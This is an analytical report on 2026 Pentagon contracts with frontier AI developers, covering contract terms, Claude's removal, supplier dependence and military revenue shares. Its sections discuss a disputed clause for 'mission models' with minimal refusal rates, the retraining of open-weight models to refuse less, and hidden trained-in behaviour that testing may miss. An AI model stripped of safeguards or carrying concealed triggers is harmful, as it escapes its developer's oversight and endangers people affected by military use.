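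In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, The Intercept describes contract papers it obtained with help from a legal group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. All four companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". They also agreed to an exchange of information that goes well beyond a normal software sale.

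The Pentagon may give the developers its plans for adopting AI and test data from military tasks. It may also brief them on military missions and threats to inform how they develop and release their technology. In return, the developers comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and brief officials on how well their models perform and what future models may be able to do. Google also agreed to brief the military on how America's adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on responsible use. Some of these briefings take place in classified settings.

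Engineers and policy experts from the companies also join officials in tabletop exercises, where they talk through an imagined crisis and decide how to respond. The contracts also include sessions on "risk forecasting", in which developers predict the dangers of models that do not exist yet. The Pentagon says it wants to avoid being surprised by what the next generation of models can do.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. She thought their forecasts so far had offered little evidence and favoured speculative dangers that made the companies look important. The same objection applies to their advice on strategy, because a company that sells AI models is unlikely to recommend buying fewer of them. But the developers know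 things about their unreleased models that nobody else does. The Pentagon could reduce the conflict by paying independent testers to check what the developers tell it.

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told The Intercept that the documents show engineers working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on surveillance, targeting and killing. The contracts clearly show close cooperation, and they mention intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems" as areas for improving the models. They are weaker evidence that developers have built targeting systems, because the government redacted many of the products it ordered and an autonomous system is not necessarily a weapon.

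Later versions of the contracts added more products, which the government also redacted. An OpenAI amendment dated 27 February 2026 provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in each region. The text of its "System Oversight" section is entirely redacted. The released papers for Google and xAI contain no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network agreements, so its absence does not show that those companies have less oversight.

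Contracts like these also have to settle what happens to military data. An officer's question to a model may be sensitive, and the developer might want to keep it to improve the model. An October 2026 legal note on Mondaq advises companies to state in the contract whether they may train on such data. It also warns that a proposed government-wide purchasing rule could give the government broad ownership of any customised version of a model. Commercial firms had similar worries about their designs in the 1990s. The published passages from the frontier developers' agreements do not settle whether developers may train on military data or who owns customised models.

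### Did OpenAI agree to "minimal refusal rates"?

The refusals that developers train into their models can interfere with ordinary military work. For example, a bomb-disposal officer may need to know exactly how an explosive device works, but a civilian chatbot might reasonably decline to explain it.

One of the released OpenAI documents, contract modification P00003, describes "mission models" with "minimal refusal rates", meaning special versions of OpenAI's technology that would turn down military requests as rarely as possible. OpenAI denies that it ever agreed to this. Its spokesperson said that the document was an earlier draft, that OpenAI had rejected the wording and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). The Pentagon also says it was a draft.

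There are good reasons to doubt that account. The Intercept asked only for final, signed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A separate page shows that OpenAI and the government both signed an expanded version of P00003 on 6 February 2026. When Biddle asked whether the document with the refusal clause was the final one, the government's lawyer in the case said it was. A few hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

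None of this proves that OpenAI accepted the clause. The signatures are on a separate page, and a draft and a final version could both have carried the number P00003. The government could settle the matter by releasing the signed text with that passage visible.

Both sides' accounts establish that the Pentagon wanted the clause, since OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed it. A model that rarely refuses can still have safeguards, because the developer can run filters around it and the contract can forbid certain uses. But training a model to refuse less would remove a safeguard that works even when nobody at the company can see what the user is asking.

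### The "all lawful uses" term

In the strategy memo of 9 January, Hegseth ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July (Department of War, 2026). He added that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

Under such a term, the Pentagon and its lawyers decide what the military may do with a model, subject to the courts and Congress. Anthropic refused the term for classified work unless it excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

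These exceptions matter because American law is permissive in both areas. No statute bans autonomous weapons. The main restriction is the Pentagon's own policy, Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Pentagon can rewrite that policy without Congress's approval. It can also buy data about Americans, such as the locations of their phones, from commercial brokers. An AI model could search such data far faster than human analysts, and most surveillance laws predate that ability.

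The case for the term is that elected governments, not private companies, should decide how a country fights, and that a commander cannot rely on a supplier that may object halfway through an operation. This is a strong argument against letting a developer veto individual missions. It is weaker against limits that both sides agree on before signing, because a commander would know about them in advance.

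In the memo, Hegseth also wrote that he wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. He argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that a model does not behave as its users intend. The memo gave a new board the power to waive any internal requirement that slowed adoption, unless the requirement was imposed by law.

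Seven projects were to set the pace. Agent Network is developing AI agents to help manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Swarm Forge pairs elite military units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting. Open Arsenal aims to turn intelligence about enemy equipment into new weapons within hours. GenAI.mil, the most visible of the seven, gives staff ordinary access to commercial models.

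Much of the memo reads like technology-push. Hegseth mentions adversaries, but he describes a race "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation". He asked officials to measure how quickly they deployed AI and how much people used it, as well as its effect on missions. Military exercises that made no meaningful use of AI would face a funding review. Goodman's interviewees in the 1990s also tended to cite the availability of a technology before they cited any threat.

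### Eight companies on classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the first announcement named seven companies and the Pentagon added Oracle a few hours later. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says that all eight will supply AI for networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 covers secret information, and the Pentagon uses Level 7 for more sensitive networks.

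| Company | What it mainly offers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Frontier models whose weights the developer keeps |
| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | Cloud computing, with AI tools of their own or from other developers |
| Nvidia, Reflection | Models with published weights |

The agreements with SpaceX and OpenAI completed preliminary deals reached in February. Goldman (2026) reports in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* that OpenAI reached its preliminary terms hours after President Trump ordered an end to Anthropic's contracts. The agreements with Nvidia and Reflection were new, according to To Vima's *ΗΠΑ* (2026). Reflection, a start-up founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, had not yet released a model to the public.

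The announcement says that the military may use all eight companies' technology for "lawful operational use", and Oracle (2026) describes its own terms as "lawful use". Neither statement lists exceptions or prices. Yet TechSpot reports that several of the companies have said the military will not use their technology for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Either their contracts contain unpublished exceptions, or the companies are relying on existing law and the Pentagon's stated intentions.

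On 6 July Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, asked Hegseth for the full terms of all eight agreements, including changes that either side had proposed during negotiations. She asked whether the terms were identical, whether the Pentagon had offered any company narrower language than it had offered Anthropic, and why it had chosen Reflection. She also asked whether the contracts allow surveillance that picks up Americans' information incidentally. She requested answers by 20 July, but no reply is publicly known. The contract pages that became public in September came from The Intercept's lawsuit.

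### OpenAI's limits and its published wording

OpenAI is the only one of these developers to have published a substantial part of its contract wording. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), posted on 28 February and updated on 2 March, lists three "red lines", or uses that the company will not allow. It also quotes the clauses meant to enforce the red lines, but these clauses are narrower than the red lines themselves.

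| Red line | Published wording | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No directing of autonomous weapons | The military will not use the system to "independently direct" such weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Weapons for which no rule requires human control |
| No mass domestic surveillance | The military shall not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans | Information about Americans that it collects incidentally |
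| No high-stakes automated decisions | The system will not take over decisions that the same rules reserve for a person | Decisions that no rule reserves for a person |

The contract's wording on surveillance improved after OpenAI announced the deal. The original ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The March version rules out deliberate tracking, including with data bought from commercial brokers, which closes the most obvious gap. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cites an Axios report that the two sides had not formally signed the revision when OpenAI published it. In July, Warren asked whether the February language still applied.

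OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change in policy could not loosen the limits. The published text only partly supports this. It cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, but the sentence about autonomous weapons refers only to "Department policy", which could mean whatever policy is in force at the time.

OpenAI relies more on its technical controls than on the contract. It runs the models in the cloud, behind filters it can update, and does not install them on drones or other equipment in the field. Staff with security clearances work alongside the military. OpenAI argues that these arrangements let it verify for itself that nobody crosses its red lines, and that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board.

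That last argument is convincing for a drone that must keep working after an enemy jams its radio, but less so for a system in which a model in a data centre selects targets and sends them to weapons elsewhere. The filters would have to detect such requests among thousands of legitimate questions about military operations. If OpenAI found a violation, it could end the contract, but this would be a drastic step during a war.

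The Intercept (2026) reported in March that neither OpenAI nor the government would release the contract itself. The oversight section of the papers released in September was redacted, so outsiders still cannot test OpenAI's claim that its agreement has more safeguards than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

### What the military does with the models

Most people in the armed forces who use commercial AI do so through GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. More than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors are eligible to use it, and 1.3 million had done so by 1 May. The Pentagon says they had written "tens of millions" of prompts and set up hundreds of thousands of agents.

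Reaching 1.3 million users in five months is impressive, but the amount of use is modest. Tens of millions of prompts works out at roughly one to four per person per week, though a smaller group of heavy users may account for much of that. The Pentagon also says the platform has cut many tasks "from months to days", but its announcement does not identify the tasks or explain how the saving was measured.

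OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined the Pentagon's generative AI portal on 31 August, more than eight months after officials said they would soon follow Gemini. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that all three can handle sensitive information but not classified information. The military version of ChatGPT is for document-heavy work such as planning, policy, logistics and administration. One expected use is filling in travel forms.

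Officials who use GenAI.mil have mixed opinions of it. One told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that staff may not submit work unless they have run it through AI at least once. Another pays for Anthropic's Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. This official complained that GenAI.mil could not read email, connect to other software or build agents. The last complaint seems to conflict with the Pentagon's figure of hundreds of thousands of agents, but the official may have meant more capable agents than the platform allows.

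Classified use is closer to combat, and far fewer figures are available for it. Claude was the first frontier model in wide use on classified networks, mainly because Anthropic had partnered with Palantir, which was already approved for classified work. Palantir supplies the Maven Smart System, software that grew out of a Pentagon project to analyse drone and satellite footage. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon also used Claude directly to analyse images and other intelligence under its July 2025 agreement. It cites two people familiar with the technology, who said American forces were using it in the war with Iran.

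The Brennan Center, a policy institute that has criticised the military's use of AI, summarises press reports about that war. They describe AI systems that generated hundreds of recommended targets, located them, ranked them by importance and assessed whether an attack would be legal. The military reportedly also used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. These reports rely largely on anonymous sources. They rarely separate the language model's work from that of the older Maven software around it, so it is hard to say how much any strike depended on a frontier developer.

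Developers themselves may not know how the military uses their tools. The Intercept reports that an American airstrike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in that strike, he said he did not know.

By September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work from Anthropic's models to those of other companies, according to Emil Michael, the official in charge of research and engineering. He also told reporters that the Maven work had moved months earlier. He said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Michael had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute with Anthropic, so he had reason to present the change as a success. Users' preferences and a model's speed also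 don't show how accurate the model is. Warren had asked in her letter what tests the Pentagon runs to compare the accuracy of different companies' models on a given task.

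## Could the Pentagon do without commercial AI developers?

In 2026 the Pentagon removed Anthropic's Claude from military systems and replaced it with models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Nvidia. These are also commercial companies, so the change is weak evidence that the Pentagon could manage without the industry. Replacing one supplier requires only a competitor with a similar product, but doing without the industry would require another source of frontier models.

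### Removing Claude

The 2024 deal that brought Claude onto classified networks involved Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which supplied the cloud computing, according to Fortune (2026). By early 2026 Claude was part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, and officials also used it to write one-page briefs for their superiors, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline.

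On 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Anthropic's products. A memo of 6 March then gave commanders 180 days, until 2 September. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors had the same 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products in their Pentagon work. Only the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, could grant exemptions, and she would consider them only for critical operations with no workable alternative.

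Many users did not want to switch from Claude. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report from March, describes staff who delayed because they were still using Claude to automate their work. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to stall in the hope of a settlement. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reports that military users were still slow to give up Claude in May.

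Contractors also had trouble working out what the ban covered. The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September, ahead of the Pentagon's deadline, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026). But by mid-October the Pentagon had still not posted the formal exclusion order it needed to apply the ban broadly, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

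On 5 October, a little over seven months after Hegseth's order and about five weeks after his deadline, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The actual date is less certain. Emil Michael claimed that the Maven work had moved months before September, but several people told the BBC that the military was still using Claude a week before the announcement, including in operations against Iran, and that Claude was part of Maven. These accounts could both be true if Palantir had the replacements ready and some users hadn't moved to them. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "sort of war activities" or supply-chain work, a narrower claim than the Pentagon's statement in October.

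Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that replacing Anthropic's AI at the Pentagon had no operational impact. Users can now choose models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, or open-weight models (those with published weights) such as Nvidia's Nemotron, Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*. Sankar had a commercial reason to say the change had no impact, because Palantir sells customers the ability to switch models. Outsiders can't check his claim without a public comparison of errors and working time before and after the change.

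The military kept fighting a war while it changed models, which is good evidence that Claude was replaceable. But it could switch gradually because Claude kept working in the meantime. Anthropic's ordinary customers had no such transition period in June, when the government's export order led the company to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at once.

### Why switching is slow

Security officials must approve a model and the computer system around it before the military can use the model. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) explains that the Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment in which the model runs. The National Security Agency then looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out. Work on the military version of ChatGPT began in February 2026, and an OpenAI official expected it to be ready in early July, but it was not ready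 until the end of August.

Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon replaced Claude faster than that. One possible reason is that Maven and the cloud computers it runs on already had approval. Another is that Hegseth's January memo had allowed officials to waive internal rules that slowed the adoption of AI.

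Engineers must also rebuild whatever depends on the old model. Maven used prompts and automated workflows that engineers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir had to rewrite parts of its software. For example, a workflow might use a model to list the vehicles mentioned in a report, then pass the list to a mapping program. A new model might use different names for the vehicles, or add a sentence of explanation that the mapping program cannot read. Engineers would have to rewrite the instructions, test them on old reports and repeat this for every other workflow. Lauren Kahn, a CSET analyst and former defence official, told the BBC that the delay in removing Claude showed that such models are "not just plug and play".

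Staff who switch models also have to learn which questions the new one tends to get wrong, because what they learned from months of using the old one is of little use. One contractor told Reuters that the Pentagon's IT staff hated the removal because they had "finally gotten operators comfortable using AI".

The models have different strengths. The same contractor said Grok, which Michael had praised for its speed, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. A defence official told Nextgov that they preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for working with text. A replacement that is better on average can therefore still be worse at the task a particular office needs it for.

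Michael told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because any developer can fall behind. If two models already have approval for the same network, and engineers have tested important workflows on both, the Pentagon has done much of the work of switching in advance. Keeping two models ready is the closest equivalent to the old second-source rule for chips, but it takes more work, because engineers must test again whenever either model changes.

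Offering several models on one website doesn't by itself ensure that the Pentagon can replace a supplier. One defence official described GenAI.mil as "a collection of stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into", according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. An office that builds its agents with one company's tools may have to rebuild them if it switches to another's. A second supplier also doesn't help if it refuses the same use as the first, or if both rely on a cloud provider that fails.

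### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's armed forces had no supplier that could replace Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. In 2022 they sent naval drones carrying explosives towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones lost their Starlink connection near the coast and never reached the ships.

Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) originally reported that Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, had told engineers to switch off Starlink coverage around Crimea. Musk replied that Starlink had never been active there, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it because SpaceX would have become complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted this correction. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said Musk's interference had allowed Russian ships to keep firing missiles at Ukrainian cities.

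Even on Musk's own account, a company executive decided whether a US ally could carry out a military operation. He had some reason to fear escalation, and declining to extend a service is different from cutting it off during an attack. In July 2025, Reuters made the more serious allegation that Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage during Ukraine's counteroffensive in autumn 2022, including in parts of the Kherson region, and that troops there lost communications. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

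SpaceX's control of Starlink has also helped Ukraine. In February 2026 the company worked with the Ukrainian government to block unregistered terminals, which cut off many Russian units that had been using the network without permission.

The Pentagon began paying for some of Ukraine's Starlink service in 2023. A contract like this can oblige a supplier to provide coverage in agreed places, which is better than relying on its goodwill, but it doesn't provide another supplier if the first breaks the contract. The Pentagon was in a stronger position with Claude because several other companies sold similar models.

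### Could the government build its own model?

In March 2026 several news outlets reported that the Pentagon was developing its own alternatives to Claude. Their evidence was a Bloomberg interview with Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. Mint's *Anthropic shut out of US defence deals* quotes him as saying that the department was bringing "multiple LLMs into the appropriate government-owned environments". LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of model behind Claude and ChatGPT. His statement most naturally means that the department was installing companies' models on government systems. Stanley's office became the Super Intelligence Office in November, and he now speaks of "sovereign Super Intelligence", but ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that the office's existing programmes will continue as before.

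The armed forces have built popular chatbots. The Air Force's NIPRGPT opened in June 2024 and had 700,000 users before it closed in December 2025 to make way for GenAI.mil, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. The Army's CamoGPT had 75,000 users when the U.S. Army published *Army Intelligence*, and it could handle classified data. The Army kept CamoGPT after GenAI.mil opened, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

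These projects show that the government can build the software around a model. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) describes a platform that lets users query a language model and retrieves documents to inform its answers. Neither service trained a frontier model, which is the expensive part. NIPRGPT also shows that government ownership doesn't prevent disruption. DefenseScoop reports that when it closed, users lost their chat histories and the Air Force gave them no tool for exporting their work.

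Developers rarely publish what they spend on training. In 2024 Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that training a single model would cost $10 billion or more sometime between 2025 and 2027. Data centre costs are easier to establish, and the table compares them with the Pentagon's research budget. The company plans are forecasts from February 2026, and Amazon's includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as warehouses.

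| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pentagon R&D request for fiscal 2026 | $112.9 billion |
| Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026 | $115.8 billion |
| Amazon's planned capital spending in 2026 | about $200 billion |
| Alphabet's (Google's parent) planned capital spending in 2026 | $175–185 billion |
| One AI data centre using a gigawatt of power (rough industry estimate) | about $50 billion |

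Nvidia's customers spent more on its products in three months than the Pentagon requested for a year of research and development. The Pentagon could not match the industry's investment, and Goodman had argued much the same about computers in the 1990s.

The Pentagon would not need to match the whole industry's spending to train one model, however. A $50 billion data centre whose chips last five years costs about $10 billion a year, or 9% of the Pentagon's R&D request. Electricity, researchers and failed experiments would add several billion more. Congress could afford this if it considered the project essential, but most of the R&D budget already goes to particular aircraft, missiles and other systems. The project would also be far larger than the computing projects the government is used to. El Capitan, the Energy Department's supercomputer for nuclear weapons research, cost about $600 million.

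The Pentagon would find it harder to keep up with commercial developers than to build a first model. Commercial developers spread their costs over millions of customers and learn from how those customers use their products. The Pentagon would pay the full cost of each new generation for a much smaller group of users. It would also have to recruit researchers on government salaries, or hire a contractor that could pay them more. A government model would make it less dependent on AI developers, but it would still rely on commercial technology because it would buy its chips from companies like Nvidia.

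A single, well-funded government model might make sense for secret work that companies refuse to do, but it would be a poor replacement for commercial AI in everything the armed forces now use it for. The Soviet Union, which could build excellent submarines, was unable to reproduce the American computer industry for much the same reason.

### Running open-weight models

The Pentagon can get much of the control it wants at far lower cost by running open-weight models on its own computers. The developer can't withdraw or alter a copy the Pentagon holds, and military engineers can retrain it to refuse fewer requests. France's armed forces ministry already runs an internal service this way. The Pentagon also has some experience with open-weight models, since one of them, Nemotron, was among the replacements for Claude.

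The disadvantage of open-weight models is that the best models are closed. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. The leading open-weight models were Chinese then and still are. The Pentagon is unlikely to trust them with classified work, because a developer can train a model to behave differently in particular circumstances and testing may not reveal it.

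The best American open-weight models are further behind the closed models than the best Chinese ones are. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which roughly matched o4-mini, one of its smaller closed models from four months earlier, but not its best model. There is no agreed measure of the gap in late 2026, but six months to a year behind the closed models on public sale is a plausible estimate. The leading developers also have stronger models that they have not released.

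How much the Pentagon needs the newest models depends on the task. A year-old model can still summarise reports and draft forms well. In cyber warfare, a slightly better model may let one side find a software flaw first. Michael himself called Anthropic's Mythos "a separate national security moment" in May, and a source told the BBC that Pentagon employees used Mythos models throughout the dispute.

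With open weights, the Pentagon also depends on companies being willing to publish them. Nvidia can justify giving models away because they encourage people to buy its chips. If American companies stopped publishing, the Pentagon could keep using its existing copies, but those copies would fall further behind each year unless it paid to improve them.

### Paying a company for dedicated production

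The Pentagon could also pay a commercial developer to build systems for the government alone. OpenAI has already made tools that run inside a secure perimeter for the national laboratories' work on nuclear weapons safety, according to Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* (2025). The Pentagon has also discussed secure facilities where companies could train military versions of their models on classified data, according to The AI Report's *Pentagon Plans Secure Environments for AI Training on Classified Data*, which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Adapting an existing model costs far less than training one from scratch, because commercial customers have paid for most of the work.

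The Pentagon tried a similar arrangement with chips. By the early 2000s it needed advanced chips that no one had tampered with, for uses such as code-breaking and weapons. The National Security Agency had its own small factory at Fort Meade, Maryland, but modernising it would have cost too much. Military orders were only about 1% of the chip market, and a commercial factory had to run at high volume to cover the cost of its equipment.

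In 2004 the government therefore started the Trusted Foundry programme, which paid IBM for guaranteed access to its American factories. IBM made military chips on the same production lines as commercial ones, with security controls on the staff and designs. It could put several customers' designs on one silicon wafer, which made small orders affordable.

The government's contract with IBM was worth about $600 million over ten years, or $60 million a year. IBM's newest factory, in East Fishkill, New York, had cost about $2.5 billion. If its equipment lasted five years, replacing it would have cost about $500 million a year. The government's entire annual payment would have covered only 12% of that, and IBM's commercial customers had to pay for the rest.

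The Pentagon's reliance on IBM for sensitive chips worked well while IBM wanted to make them. But IBM's chip business was losing money, and in October 2014 the company announced that it would pay GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take it over. GlobalFoundries belonged to an investment fund owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, so the business that made some of America's most sensitive chips would have a foreign owner. The sale went through in July 2015 after a government security review, and the Pentagon kept its access through an American subsidiary of GlobalFoundries with special security arrangements. In October 2015, GAO told Congress that relying on a single source had left the Pentagon's future access to trusted leading-edge chips uncertain.

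In 2018 the new owner, GlobalFoundries, stopped developing the next generation of chips because it could not justify the investment, and in 2019 it agreed to sell the East Fishkill factory. The Pentagon began to rely more on testing chips and protecting designs so that it could use ordinary commercial factories. In 2024 the government awarded Intel up to $3 billion to make secure chips for the military, five times the value of the original IBM contract.

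A similar deal with an AI developer could require the company to leave a complete copy of its model on government computers. The Pentagon could then keep using that copy if the company refused further work, changed owners or closed. IBM could not have handed over a factory so easily. But a missile can use the same chip for decades, while a frontier model may fall behind its competitors within months. If the developer had stopped making models, the contract would do little to help the Pentagon get a newer one.

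## How much of AI developers' revenue comes from the military?

Military contracts bring the largest AI developers very little of their revenue. The clearest figure comes from Anthropic, which told investors that government contracts account for less than 1% of its annual revenue. The military's share is probably smaller still, because the figure covers civilian agencies as well as the Pentagon. Reuters found the figure in a draft of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, and Mint carried the report in early October 2026. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October. The figure deserves more trust than most that developers release, because investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus.

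The dollar value of 1% depends on which period Anthropic meant. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) gives revenue of $4.59 billion for 2025, which would put government contracts below $46 million. Revenue in the twelve months to September 2026 was about $35 billion, which would put them below $350 million. If Anthropic meant the later period, the share may be low partly because in February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, but that order cannot explain a low share in 2025.

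### Anthropic's contract in proportion

Anthropic signed a two-year agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025 with a ceiling of $200 million, according to the company's announcement. The agreement could therefore bring in at most $100 million a year on average.

Anthropic's run-rate revenue (a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year) had passed $47 billion by May 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The contract's maximum of $100 million a year was about 0.2% of that. By the end of October the run-rate had reached $81 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* (2026), and $100 million would have been 0.12% of it.

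The contract was larger relative to Anthropic's revenue when the company signed it. Revenue was $1.38 billion in the quarter from July to September 2025, according to ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa con los resultados* (2026). That is equivalent to $5.5 billion a year, of which $100 million is 1.8%. In the first half of 2025, when the company was presumably negotiating the deal, revenue was only $1.16 billion. Doubling that to estimate a full year gives a share of 4.3%.

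American accounting rules require companies to disclose any customer that provides 10% or more of their revenue, so 10% is a reasonable threshold for a customer that would be hard for a company to lose. The table shows how large a yearly contract would have to be to reach that threshold. The OpenAI figures come from sources discussed below.

| Developer and period | Revenue at a yearly rate | $100 million as a share | Yearly contract equal to 10% |
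|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.3 billion | 4.3% | $230 million |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2025 | $5.5 billion | 1.8% | $550 million |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $47 billion | 0.2% | $4.7 billion |
| Anthropic, end of October 2026 | $81 billion | 0.1% | $8.1 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | 0.8% | $1.3 billion |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | $50 billion | 0.2% | $5.0 billion |

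At Anthropic's October revenue rate, a customer would have to pay 81 times the contract's yearly maximum to provide 10% of the company's revenue. Fortune (2026) puts all federal spending on technology at about $140 billion a year, so that payment would be nearly 6% of the total.

A contract that provides a tiny share of a company's revenue can still be large compared with its other contracts. Only around 250 of Anthropic's customers spent $10 million or more in the twelve months to September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). If the Pentagon had spent up to its contract's ceiling, it would have been one of Anthropic's biggest customers. The people selling to it would have cared a great deal about keeping it, though losing it would not have threatened the company.

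### Ceilings and money actually committed

These sums count the full $200 million as spent. According to HigherGov, a company that compiles procurement records, the Pentagon legally committed itself to pay Anthropic only $1,999,998 when it made the award. That was 1% of the $200 million ceiling and about 0.04% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at the time.

The other developers got the same amount. EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025) reports an identical award to Google, and its *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025) reports a fourth award, to a company called AIQ Phase. xAI almost certainly signed through AIQ Phase, because the contract numbers run in sequence and xAI is the only one of the four developers otherwise missing from the list. The four awards had a combined ceiling of $800 million and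 combined initial commitments of just under $8 million.

OpenAI's record is the most up to date, and on 31 March 2026, more than nine months after the award, HigherGov still listed total obligations of $2.0 million. Amendments had extended the agreement by a year and raised its recorded value by one dollar. By then, OpenAI had reached a preliminary deal to put its models on classified networks. The Pentagon may therefore have been paying for that work under another agreement, or may not have committed the money yet.

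Federal agencies have obligated a much smaller share of the potential value of their AI contracts in recent years. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* (2026) reports that they had obligated $261 million of a potential $355 million (74%) in 2022, compared with $7.2 billion of a potential $91.8 billion (8%) in its 2026 figures. New contracts start with most of their money unspent, and some of these obligations will grow. But adding up the contracts' potential values would overstate what AI companies have earned from the government by a factor of more than ten.

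Some military contracts never bring in their maximum value. In 2021 the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to about $22 billion for augmented-reality goggles. Soldiers who tested them complained of headaches and nausea, the Army never bought them in large numbers, and Microsoft handed the programme to the weapons maker Anduril in 2025.

### OpenAI

When OpenAI won its award in June 2025, Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) calculated that the $200 million equalled 2% of the company's claimed recurring revenue of $10 billion a year. The comparison was fair then because the Pentagon expected the work to take about a year. The agreement now covers two years, so the maximum averages $100 million a year, or 1% of the 2025 revenue figure.

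OpenAI has also grown since then. Its 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion, according to press reports summarised in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors). By October 2026, it was earning at a rate of $50 billion a year (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*).

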